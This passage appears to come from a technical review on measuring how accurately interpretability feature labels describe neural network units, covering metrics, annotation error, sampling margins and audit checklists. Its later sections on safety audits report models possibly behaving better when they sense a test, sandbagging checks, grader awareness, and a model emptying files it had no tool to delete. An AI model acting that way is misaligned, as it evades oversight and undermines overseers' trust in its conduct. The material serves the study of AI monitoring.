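The best threshold is so high partly because, under this rule, one unrelated token above it is enough for a false positive, and an image has many tokens. If 2% of unrelated tokens pass and an image has 100 independent tokens, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. A method that averages or counts tokens might work best with a lower threshold.

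The same direction can look excellent or poor depending on whether each input is a token or a whole image. If a tenth of the concept's tokens pass the threshold, sensitivity is 0.10 per token but may be close to 1 per image, because an image counts as detected when one of its tokens passes. Network Dissection, which scores units by location, would give such a detector a low score.

Sparse autoencoder features were an exception. Detection worked about equally well whether Goldberg and colleagues used a small or a large part of the activation range, probably because training already sets most weak activations to zero. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that the remaining weak activations carry information. A high threshold may be necessary to get a reliable signal from a direction in an ordinary layer, but it could discard real evidence about what a sparse feature responds to.

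### Inputs that should activate a feature but don't

A sample of activating inputs, weak or strong, can't reveal the inputs a unit misses. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a common failure in which a neuron's top inputs all share a concept, but other inputs with that concept don't activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. The method doesn't use a description of the feature, so a badly worded label can't cause a low result.

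They applied it to a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. The usual score did not show that these features were unreliable. Across all tested features, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.24.

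Some of the new texts failed to activate a feature, possibly because they were poor imitations of texts that did. To check this, people compared 62 of these with activating texts and rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable. Genuine activating texts got that rating 83% of the time, so poor imitation can explain few of the failures.

The 6% may not be typical of the whole autoencoder, because Tian and colleagues could test only about a fifth of the features they sampled. They left out rare features and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short, which may have favored simpler features.

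Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders. One known cause of missed inputs is feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, doesn't fire because a more specific one, such as one for algebra, fires instead. Brenner and Gefeller's model, in which errors cluster near the cutoff, doesn't describe these misses. The mathematics feature can fail to fire on a text that is entirely about algebra, so adding borderline examples to a test set won't necessarily reveal the problem.

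Ten of the 15 example texts were the ones that activated the feature most strongly, and the selection of the other five also favored strong activations. The new texts therefore mostly imitate strong examples, which correspond to severe cases in medicine. A feature that fires on nearly all the new texts could still miss many weaker examples of the same concept.

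## Wrong concept annotations and too few positive examples

Every score so far relies on a reference standard to identify which inputs contain the concept. The standard may be human annotators, a dataset's own labels or a model, and it contains mistakes. When a concept is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false positives than there are real examples. A rare concept also leaves few positive examples in the probe data, so chance strongly affects the score.

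### How annotation errors distort a score

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to say whether images contained a concept. Judged against ImageNet's labels, the workers were wrong 13% of the time.

Suppose this 13% error rate applies equally to images with and without the concept, and 100 of 10,000 images contain it. A worker would correctly mark 87 of the 100 and wrongly mark 1,287 of the other 9,900, so only about 6% of the marked images would contain the concept. The final version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), reports an error rate of 23%, which would lower the share to about 3%.

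The next table shows how 13% annotation errors affect the fixed unit from the earlier calculations, which has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99.

| Score | Base rate 50%, no errors | Base rate 50%, 13% errors | Base rate 1%, no errors | Base rate 1%, 13% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| PPV | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| IoU | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
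| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| AUROC, concept as truth | 0.895 | 0.79 | 0.895 | 0.52 |

At a base rate of 1%, most inputs marked as containing the concept don't contain it, and the unit correctly doesn't fire on them. These cases count as misses, so the measured sensitivity is 0.06. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate when the annotations are correct, but here it falls almost to chance. PPV hardly changes because it uses only the inputs on which the unit fires, and nearly half of those contain the concept.

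Annotation errors also favor common concepts. When 13% of annotations are wrong, a label keeps 55% of its true correlation if the concept's base rate is 10%, but only 21% if it is 1% and 7% if it is 0.1%.

These figures are based on the assumption that the annotators' mistakes are independent of when the unit fires. If the annotators mistake wolves for dogs and the unit also fires on wolves, the measured agreement can be higher than the true agreement.

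### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let r be the share of inputs with the concept that annotators mark, and f the share of inputs without it that they mark. If the base rate is p, the share of all inputs that they mark is

m = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

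In the example, annotators mark 13.74% of the images, so the corrected base rate is 0.0074 / 0.74, or 1%.

The formula assumes that r is greater than f, that both values are known, and that they apply to the data being corrected. For a rare concept, a small error in f causes a large relative error in the result. If someone used 13% when the annotators' true f was 12%, the formula would give a base rate of −0.3%. If they used 13% when the true f was 14%, it would give 2.3%, more than twice the true base rate.

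One can correct an agreement score by applying the formula separately to inputs where the unit fires and inputs where it is silent, then combining the results using the firing rate, as with a balanced sample. This requires r and f to be the same in both groups.

For the fixed unit at a base rate of 1%, annotators would mark 46.1% of the firing inputs, which the formula corrects to 44.7%, the true PPV. They would mark 13.15% of the silent inputs, which the formula corrects to 0.2%. But the 0.2% depends entirely on the small gap between 13.15% and f, which is 13%. Shrinking the standard error to a third of that gap would take about 460,000 annotated silent inputs, and f would have to be known just as precisely. The correction is therefore practical for PPV, but much less so for the sensitivity of a unit to a rare concept.

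**Language models as annotators.** Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, analyze the same problem for a system at Pinterest. Every day, a language model labels a sample of content so that the company can estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. The relative error in the measured share is approximately

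f / p − (1 − r + f)

If 0.1% of views are of violating content, and the model finds 90% of those views and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the measured share of violating views is 90% too high. About half of the flagged views are false positives. With recall r, missed violations can lower the measured share by at most 1 − r, or 10% here, but the effect of false positives has no such limit. Dobi and colleagues therefore design their prompts to minimize false positives while keeping recall acceptable.

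Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected share. Dobi and colleagues recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or once the model's bias relative to human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. They estimate r and f by having people check a random part of the daily sample. A conveniently chosen test set could give misleading values if some kinds of content are harder to judge than others. The values also don't carry over between models, because recall differed by at least ten percentage points between individual models.

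An evaluator who uses a language model to annotate concepts could run the same check. The annotator would need to be very accurate, because for a concept with a base rate of 0.1%, mislabeling one in a thousand negatives produces about as many false positives as true positives.

### Human error rates change with prevalence

People who rarely see a positive example tend to answer "no" more often, so they miss more positives and raise fewer false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous "blast" cells. When 10% of the images showed blast cells, the students missed 51% of those images on average.

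Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate. If each person is independently right with probability s, a majority of three is right with probability s³ + 3s²(1 − s), which is less than s whenever s is below one half. More votes therefore help only if individual annotators are usually right.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform for annotating medical images. Blast cells made up 20% of the images to be labeled. Participants also saw images, mixed in with these, on which they learned the right answer, and either 20% or 50% of those showed blast cells. When that share was 20%, individuals who answered yes or no missed roughly 35–40% of the blast cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other images. When it was 50%, they missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms, even though the images to be labeled were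 no different.

Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to fit a correction that multiplies the log-odds of each probability by one number and adds another:

corrected log-odds = α × log-odds + β

The researchers corrected each person's answers, averaged nine answers per image, and then corrected the averages. When 20% of the feedback images showed blast cells, this method gave a miss rate of about 9% and a false alarm rate of about 3%. Pooling nine yes-or-no answers gave a miss rate of 28%. Both corrections were necessary, because correcting only the individuals' answers gave a pooled miss rate of about 55%.

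Because prevalence affects r and f, measuring them on a balanced test set can make the Rogan-Gladen correction inaccurate. Suppose annotators have an r of 87% and an f of 13% on that set, but 60% and 5% on ordinary images, of which 1% contain the concept. They would mark 5.55% of the ordinary images, and the formula would give a base rate of −10%. Similarly, if raters see mostly images that strongly activate a unit, and the concept is common among those images, they will probably raise more false alarms than they would on random ones.

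### Unmarked positives next to generated images

Evaluations that use generated images as positives count all ordinary comparison images as negatives, including the ones that match the label. The label may be a free-form phrase that no dataset has annotations for, and the generator's prompt doesn't show which ordinary images match it.

For example, take 50 generated dog images and 50,000 ordinary images, 1% of which contain an unlabeled dog. The fixed unit fires on 40 of the generated images, 400 of the ordinary images with a dog and 495 of those without one. Only the generated images are labeled as dogs, so the unit's measured PPV is 40 / 935, or 4%, although 47% of the images it fires on contain a dog.

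The effect on AUROC is much smaller. If the unit responds to generated and real dogs in the same way, an unmarked dog is as likely to score above a generated one as below it. The measured value is therefore

measured AUROC = (1 − p) × true AUROC + p / 2

This lowers the fixed unit's AUROC from 0.895 to 0.891 if 1% of the ordinary images contain a dog, and to 0.816 if 20% do. Unmarked positives therefore lower AUROC more when the concept is common. Generated images may also be unusually clear examples of the concept, which would raise the score.

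### How far chance can move a score

Correct annotations don't remove sampling error. If 10,000 inputs include ten with the concept, a single input changes the measured sensitivity by 0.10.

Yan and colleagues calculate how far a measured score can be from its true value, meaning the score on an unlimited supply of similar data. For a single label, the error exceeds their calculated margin with probability at most δ, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

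Anyone choosing the best-scoring label from a list of candidates needs the margins to hold for all of them at once, because a mediocre label may win by luck in the sample. Yan and colleagues therefore divide δ by the number of candidates, |C|. If each of 1,000 candidates has at most a 0.005% chance of exceeding its margin, the chance that any of them does so is at most 5%. If the margins hold and are all the same size, the winner's true score is at most two margins below the best candidate's, since the winner can score one margin too high and the best candidate one margin too low. Klotz and colleagues measure the effect of such lucky matches directly by using an untrained autoencoder as a baseline.

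For accuracy on n inputs, the formula is

margin = √[ln(2|C| / δ) / (2n)]

For AUROC with the concept as truth, it is

margin = √[ln(2|C| / δ) / (2p(1 − p)n)]

The remaining scores use the formula for accuracy, but n is the number of inputs in the score's denominator. For sensitivity, n is the number of inputs with the concept. For PPV, it is the number on which the feature fires, and for IoU, the number that meet at least one of these conditions. Yan and colleagues define these quantities as shares of the data in their summary table, but the derivation in their appendix shows that they must be counts.

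The next table gives the margins for the fixed unit with 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence. The first three columns are for a single candidate.

| Score | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.1%, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| AUROC, concept as truth | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
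| PPV | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| IoU | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

A useful AUROC lies between 0.5 and 1, so a margin of 0.73 is too wide to guarantee anything. Reducing the margin to 0.05 for 1,000 candidates would take about 2.1 million inputs at a base rate of 0.1%, compared with about 8,500 at 50%.

The number of candidates matters less than the base rate because it affects the margins only through a logarithm. Increasing it from one to 1,000 raises every margin by 70%, and increasing it from 1,000 to the 20,000 words that CLIP-Dissect usually tries adds only another 13%.

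The formulas give upper limits on the error, and typical errors are smaller. At a base rate of 0.1%, the fixed unit's measured AUROC would be within roughly 0.12 of its true value in 95% of samples, compared with the margin of 0.43. But the formulas assume that the inputs are independent random draws. Because pixels from the same image are not independent, a method that pools them has far less information than it would from the same number of independent pixels.

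**A narrow margin doesn't make accuracy a good metric.** Accuracy has the narrowest margin, but even that margin of 0.01 is far larger than some of the differences accuracy has to detect. As calculated earlier, removing half of an ideal unit's concept labels at a base rate of 0.1% lowers its accuracy by only 0.0005. Yan and colleagues suggest switching to another metric if AUROC's margin is too wide for a rare concept. Choosing that metric requires comparing its margin with the differences it has to detect.

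### What the simulations found

Yan and colleagues tested their formulas on artificial data with known true scores. The unit fired on 5% of inputs. One concept was present in 5% of inputs and overlapped with 60% of the unit's firings. Another was present in 0.1% of inputs, and the unit fired on 90% of those. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 datasets and recorded the 95th percentile of the error.

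Accuracy had the smallest errors for both concepts. AUROC came second for the more common one, ahead of IoU, sensitivity and PPV. For the rare concept, AUROC and sensitivity had much larger errors than PPV and IoU, as the formulas predict.

PPV and IoU have small errors partly because the scores themselves are low. For the rare concept, both have a true value of about 0.018, while AUROC's is about 0.93. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error of PPV is about 0.006, a third of its value. The standard error of AUROC is about 0.05, a ninth of its distance from chance level. Measured this way, AUROC is more precise than PPV.

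A second simulation modeled the search for a label among 1,000 candidates with base rates between 0.01% and 10%. Yan and colleagues compared the true score of the selected candidate with that of the best one. The gap shrank roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many inputs. Accuracy again had the smallest gap, followed by AUROC.

Metrics that use graded activations, such as correlation and AUPRC, have no simple formula for the margin. In simulations, their errors also shrank with the square root of the sample size. As the sample grew, AUROC did much better on real output units of an ImageNet classifier than on the artificial data. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because these units separate their classes especially well.

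Labels can change along with the scores. Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 image classifier with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 probe images. The labels for one unit included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage".

### A set of labels instead of one

Because several candidates may be within the margin of error, Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of labels. They label the unit on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the probe data and the same size as it, and count how often each concept is chosen as the label. They then add concepts to the set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

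For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs add only about 30% to the computing time, because the activations have to be computed only once.

The table shows how often the most frequent label won and how many labels were needed to cover 90% of the runs. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Base are newer image classifiers.

| Method and network | Runs won by the top label | Labels covering 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, ResNet-50 | 67% | 3.1 |
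| CLIP-Dissect, ViT-B/16 | 51% | 5.9 |
| CLIP-Dissect, ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 5.6 |
| Network Dissection, ResNet-50 | 79% | 2.1 |
| Network Dissection, ViT-B/16 | 91% | 1.3 |
| Network Dissection, ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 7.0 |

On ConvNeXt-Base, the single label that Network Dissection would normally report won barely a quarter of the runs.

Yan and colleagues also give a guarantee that the set is very likely to include the right concept if that concept is among the candidates, its true score is higher than every other candidate's by at least a fixed amount, and the probe data are large enough for that lead. The right concept should then win most runs, and the set would miss it only if all its wins were among the few runs the set doesn't cover. The formula for this probability uses p, the chance that a single run picks the wrong concept, but p and 1 − p are swapped between the theorem and its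 proof, so the formula isn't reliable as printed.

The guarantee is also weak for rare concepts. With 1,000 candidates, 50,000 images and a base rate of 0.1%, the limit on a single run's error is below 100% only if the right concept leads by more than 0.55 in AUROC, which is practically impossible. The proof also treats the runs as independent samples of new data, although they all reuse the same probe data.

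A stable label can still describe a unit poorly. Network Dissection was most stable on ViT-B/16, but *Beyond Top Activations* reports an average correlation of only 0.03 between Network Dissection's labels and unit activations in an automated test of another set of ViT-B/16 units.

### Human evaluation beyond the top images

The same study also addresses annotation errors and small samples in human evaluations. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to estimate the correlation across all images, not just a unit's top ones. Labeling 50,000 images for one unit and one description would cost about $600, so they looked for ways to use fewer images and ratings.

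**Choosing the images.** A random sample is inefficient for rare concepts. If a concept is present in 0.1% of images, 84% of random samples of 180 images don't contain a single example. Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws more often from the inputs that affect the result most. Correlation is the average, over all images, of

(standardized activation) × (standardized concept presence)

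The best sampling probability for an image is proportional to the absolute value of this product. Concept presence is unknown until the images are rated, so the procedure uses SigLIP, a CLIP-like model that matches images with text, to estimate it. The final procedure gives sampling based on this estimate a weight of 80% and uniform sampling 20%.

Each sampled image is then weighted by the inverse of how much more likely it was to be drawn than in a uniform sample, so an image 50 times as likely to be drawn gets a weight of 1/50. The uniform part of the sampling gives every image at least a fifth of its ordinary chance of selection, so no weight exceeds 5.

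Without such a limit, a few heavily weighted inputs can dominate the estimate. Dobi and colleagues sample content in a similar way, using a model's risk scores. In their simulation, raising the scores to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the original scores.

According to *Beyond Top Activations*, importance sampling needs about one-thirteenth as many images as uniform sampling for the same accuracy. The reduction depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. With 180 images per unit, importance sampling had an average error of 9% of the true correlation where SigLIP was nearly perfect, compared with 68% for uniform sampling. Where SigLIP was little better than guessing, both methods had an error of 27%.

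If each rater is wrong 23% of the time, a majority vote of three is still wrong 13% of the time. When 1% of images contain the concept, only about 6% of the images the vote marks as positive would contain it. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present in each image. The prior is either 5% for every image or SigLIP's estimate for that image. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77 / 0.23, or 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same number.

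| Answers from three raters | Majority vote | Probability with a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes | present | 66% |
| Two yes, one no | present | 15% |
| One yes, two no | absent | 2% |
| Three no | absent | 0.1% |

This calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently and at the same rate in both directions. The experiments by Epping and colleagues suggest that neither assumption is quite true, because prevalence pushes all raters toward the same answer, so the calculated probabilities are probably too close to 0 or 1. Still, Bayesian pooling cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third.

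**The savings shrank between versions.** The final version tested the methods on ten units with 600 images each, up from five units with 300 images each in the first version.

| | First version (2025) | Final version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rater error | 13% | 23% |
| Saving from importance sampling | about 30-fold | about 13-fold |
| Saving from Bayesian pooling | about 5-fold | about 3-fold |
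| Combined saving | about 150-fold | about 40-fold |
| Cost of the main study | $720 | $2,160 |

At the final study's prices, evaluating one label for one unit cost $2.16, with three raters for each of 180 images. Using SigLIP alone, without human raters, gave an error only about 15% higher than the human study's.

The main study compared five labeling methods on 100 units from ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B/16. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT were described earlier. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use language models to write descriptions, and MAIA's model can also generate and edit test images. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but was limited to one concept here. The table shows the average correlations, with SigLIP's estimates as the prior.

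| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| INVERT | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations performed best because it is the only one of the five methods designed to explain the entire range of activations. They think the language-model methods did worse because they focus on top-activating images, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of those descriptions varies.

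The size of the lead is less certain than it looks in the table. The tested version of Linear Explanations chooses its labels with SigLIP, which also supplied the prior for the ratings, so the evaluation may favor labels that SigLIP scores highly. With a 5% prior for every image, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank. It scored 0.126 against 0.102 on ResNet-50 and 0.102 against 0.093 on ViT-B/16, and neither difference was statistically significant. Two of the researchers developed both methods.

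*Beyond Top Activations* calls the correlations quite low and concludes that either the descriptions or the networks' interpretability must improve. Some units do respond to unrelated things, such as a ResNet-50 unit that activates for both trains and invertebrates. But a low base rate can also produce a low correlation. The fixed unit's correlation is 0.24 at a base rate of 0.1%, the base rate of a single ImageNet class.

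## How to check feature labels in an interpretability audit

Developers of large language models have begun to draw conclusions about safety from feature labels. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a technical report released with the model in 2025, describes a pre-release audit of the model's internals. Anthropic believes this was the first such audit of a leading language model.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. They used tests that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, for example through blackmail, and ranked features by how much their average activation had risen. The top ten included features labeled "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". Anthropic inferred that training had strengthened the model's representation of these tests as artificial. If so,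 the model might behave better in tests than in real use.

A language model wrote most of the labels, and researchers wrote the labels for features of particular interest. They interpreted a feature by looking at texts that activate it and at the output words it makes more likely. They also ran two kinds of test:

- They suppressed directions related to being tested, ten of which were autoencoder features. The model then misbehaved on up to 8–9% of 100 prompts, compared with none before. Suppressing ten random features caused no misbehavior.
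- They checked whether four of the features predicted misbehavior in an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features did so weakly, but better than chance.

These tests measure how the features affect behavior and how they are associated with it. They don't measure how often the feature labeled "fake or suspicious content" fires on genuine text, or how much fake text it misses.

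Human attention was also uneven. Anthropic lists the ten features that rose most on each of four misbehavior tests, but people wrote the labels for only 13 of these 40 entries. The other labels include "word fragments and partial tokens" and "Japanese characters and specific English words". Anthropic reports finding no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed, and adds that the experiments are "far from airtight". If the language model had given a deception feature a dull label, nobody would have had a reason to look at it again.

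In 2026, Anthropic used labeled features to watch for problems while training Claude Mythos Preview. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts to find features for a list of concepts, such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way). It flagged a training transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A language model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

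In one flagged transcript, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered emptying them. Anthropic warned that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions even when it represents doing so as morally wrong. The warning depends on the label being accurate, because a feature that also fires on ordinary workarounds would be weak evidence of guilt. Anthropic's description of the monitoring gives no sensitivity, specificity or PPV for any feature.

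More recent audits rely less on fixed labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that turns a single activation into a sentence. A language model used this tool to search transcripts for differences between what the audited model wrote and what its activations represented, and people reviewed the grouped results. Each sentence is in effect a label for one activation, and it can be wrong in the same ways as a feature label.

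### Explaining a unit

A label meant to explain a feature should be neither too broad nor too narrow. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, correlation was the best metric for detecting both faults. Rare concepts produce low correlations, so comparing a label's correlation with those of other candidate labels is more informative than applying a fixed cut-off.

Auditors often want to interpret a single firing, as with the guilt feature. PPV is then the relevant measure, and it can differ greatly between the text used to write the label and the text under audit. Suppose a feature fires on half of all passages about guilt and on one in 10,000 other passages. If the label was written from web text where 1% of passages are about guilt, the PPV there is 98%. If the audit covers coding transcripts where only one in 100,000 passages is about guilt, the PPV falls to 5%, so the label would be wrong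 for about 19 out of 20 firings.

### Using a unit as an alarm

Suppose a feature fires on 70% of transcripts in which a model deceives a user and stays silent on 99.9% of the others. If one transcript in 10,000 involves deception, a million transcripts give these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| No deception | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
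| Total | 1,070 | 998,930 | 1,000,000 |

The PPV is 70 / 1,070, or 6.5%, so reviewers would read about 15 flagged transcripts for every real case. Perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only to 9%. A PPV of 50% would require reducing false alarms from 1,000 to 70, which means a specificity of about 99.993%.

Showing that an alarm is this specific takes a lot of data. If a feature raises no false alarms on n transcripts without deception, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 / n (at 95% confidence). An auditor would therefore need about 43,000 such transcripts with no false alarms.

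A second stage of review is usually more practical. If a language model reads the 1,070 flagged transcripts and keeps 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, 63 real cases and 50 false alarms remain. The PPV rises to 56%, while the system's overall sensitivity falls from 0.70 to 0.63. Both figures would be worse if the feature and the reviewing model made errors on the same kinds of text.

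A percentile threshold can rule out a high PPV from the start. If it flags 1% of a million transcripts and only 100 of the million involve deception, at most 1% of the flags can be correct. The pipeline for Mythos Preview used such a threshold, so its later filtering steps are essential. Publishing how many transcripts entered and left each step would help readers judge how well the filtering worked.

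A detector can be useful even if its label is wrong. Anthropic reports that a detector for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a case of reward hacking in Claude Mythos 5. The flag was useful for finding misbehavior, but it isn't evidence that the label is correct.

### Claiming that a behavior is absent

Almost any alarm for a rare behavior looks reassuring when judged by negative predictive value. In the example, 99.997% of unflagged transcripts contain no deception, but the figure would be 99.99% even if the alarm never fired. A claim that the behavior is absent depends much more on the alarm's sensitivity.

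If an alarm flags none of n randomly chosen transcripts, the behavior's true rate could still be as high as about 3 / (n × sensitivity). For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a language model grade 1,000 random transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit cases. The upper limit on the rate would be 0.3% with a perfect grader, 0.4% with a sensitivity of 0.70, and 3% with a sensitivity of 0.10. Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of check could easily miss subtle sandbagging. The grader read text instead of activations, but the same calculation applies to features.

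An audit that finds no change in a deception feature during training may have missed one. It can find such a change only if the autoencoder contains a sensitive deception feature, the label reveals what the feature is, and its activation rises enough to put it on the list. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding once the previous ones hold, the audit would find the feature only 51% of the time. Someone who had put the probability of such a change at 20% should lower it only to 11% after the audit finds nothing. If the audit had a 90% chance of finding the feature, they should lower it to 2.4%.

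Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to measure whether Mythos 5 was aware that a grader would score its work. Text readouts of activations indicated that this awareness was common in some coding environments, and directions derived from contrasting prompts supported the finding. But the researchers could not measure it with autoencoder features. Anthropic suspects that either the autoencoders had no such features or the procedure for interpreting them was inadequate. An audit that used only feature labels might have reported no sign of grader awareness.

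A positive control would make claims that a feature is absent more credible. The auditors could run the same search on a model trained to deceive. If the search finds no deception feature there either, its failure to find one in the audited model is only weak evidence that the feature is absent.

### What medical checklists ask

In medicine, the STARD checklist (Standards for the Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy studies) covers what researchers should report about a study of a diagnostic test. QUADAS-2 (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies 2) helps readers assess the study's risk of bias in four areas. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains these areas, and each has a counterpart in feature labeling.

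| QUADAS-2 area | Question about a medical study | Question about a feature label |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Do the participants resemble the people who will take the test? | Do the test inputs resemble those on which auditors will use the label? |
| Index test | Did researchers fix the threshold in advance and read the test without knowing who was ill? | Did auditors fix the threshold and the label before they saw the test inputs? |
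| Reference standard | How reliable is it, and did its readers know the test result? | How often do annotators make mistakes, and could they see the activations? |
| Flow and timing | Did everyone get the same examination, soon after the test? | Did firing and silent inputs get the same annotation, and do the activations come from the audited version of the model? |

Hand-picked cases make a test look more accurate than it is. Medical researchers avoid this by recruiting every eligible patient over a fixed period. According to the radiology review, studies that didn't do this overstated accuracy by about 50%. One study of emergency doctors using ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg included every eligible patient and found a sensitivity of 70%, while other studies had reported 100%. An auditor can similarly use every transcript from a given week, or a random sample of them.

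The timing of a label check matters because features can change during training. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic trained the autoencoder on one version of the model and checked that it reconstructed the activations of other versions about as well. This is a sensible check, but a feature can keep contributing to good reconstructions while the texts that activate it change, so the labels need a separate check on the final version.

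Incorporation bias occurs when a test's result helps determine the reference standard used to judge that test. In a study of how well a scan detects failed implants, for example, a surgeon might rely partly on the scan to decide whether an implant has failed. Auditors risk the same mistake with states that a model never mentions, such as a suspicion that it is being evaluated. If the main evidence for that suspicion is that a "testing" feature fired, the firing can't also confirm the feature's label. Auditors can get more independent evidence by changing the input to make the state more or less likely, such as by announcing a test in some prompts but not in others.

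Unclear results also belong in the report. Suppose a language model checks a description against 100 texts on which a feature fires. It accepts 81, rejects 9 and gives no usable answer for 10. Leaving out the unusable answers gives a PPV of 0.90, while counting them as errors gives 0.81. Medical researchers call the stricter rule "intention to diagnose". In a review of heart scans, this rule gave an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96–0.99 for more lenient rules.

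### The procedure

1. **State the use and the population of inputs.** These determine which errors matter and what the base rate is. In simulated audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs that the model suspected a test in 7.6% of its turns, but in internal coding transcripts the figure was about 0.3%. The same feature would usually have a much lower PPV in the coding transcripts.
2. **Fix the threshold, then record it with the firing rate and the base rate.** A threshold chosen after seeing the results makes the label look better than it is. The record should also state whether one input is a token or a whole transcript, because the firing rate depends on it.
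3. **Include weak activations and hard negatives.** Firing inputs should come from the whole activation range, because a description that fits the strongest ones may fail on the rest. Silent inputs should include a random sample and a separately weighted group of near misses, such as fiction about deception for a "deception" feature.
4. **Hide the activations from annotators.** People who know that a feature fired will look harder for its concept. Adding some inputs with known answers shows how often the annotators are wrong.
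5. **Report the full two-by-two table and restore natural frequencies.** Readers can then calculate any score they need. For a balanced sample, the auditor should first reweight the counts using the firing rate.
6. **Report correlation together with sensitivity and specificity.** Correlation helps to choose between labels, while sensitivity and specificity allow readers to estimate PPV at another base rate if the mix of easy and hard cases is similar.
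7. **Give intervals and runner-up labels.** Repeating the labeling on bootstrap samples shows whether the winning label won narrowly.
8. **Repeat the check on a second probe set.** Bootstrap samples share the base rates of the original data, so they can't show whether a label won because its concept was common there.
9. **Compare the result with a baseline.** A search through many labels or features will find some good matches by chance, so the auditor should run the same search on random directions or an untrained network. Steering experiments need a baseline too. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used directions from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The number of baselines matters as well. If ten random features have no effect, up to 26% of all features could still have one (at 95% confidence).
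10. **Test the procedure on units whose concept is known.** If it picks the wrong label for these units, its labels for unknown ones deserve little trust.

### Features with known concepts

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a large set of such units. It generates artificial 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features, about 34 of which are active at a time. The features' intended firing probabilities range from 0.05% to 40%. Many of the features form hierarchies in which a "child" can be active only when its "parent" is, much as every golden retriever is a dog.

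An auditor can train a sparse autoencoder on these activations and match each unit to the known feature with the most similar direction. This match doesn't depend on how often the unit and the feature fire together, so it provides an independent check on the label that an agreement metric selects. The hierarchies also supply realistic wrong labels, since a parent is too broad and a child is too narrow.

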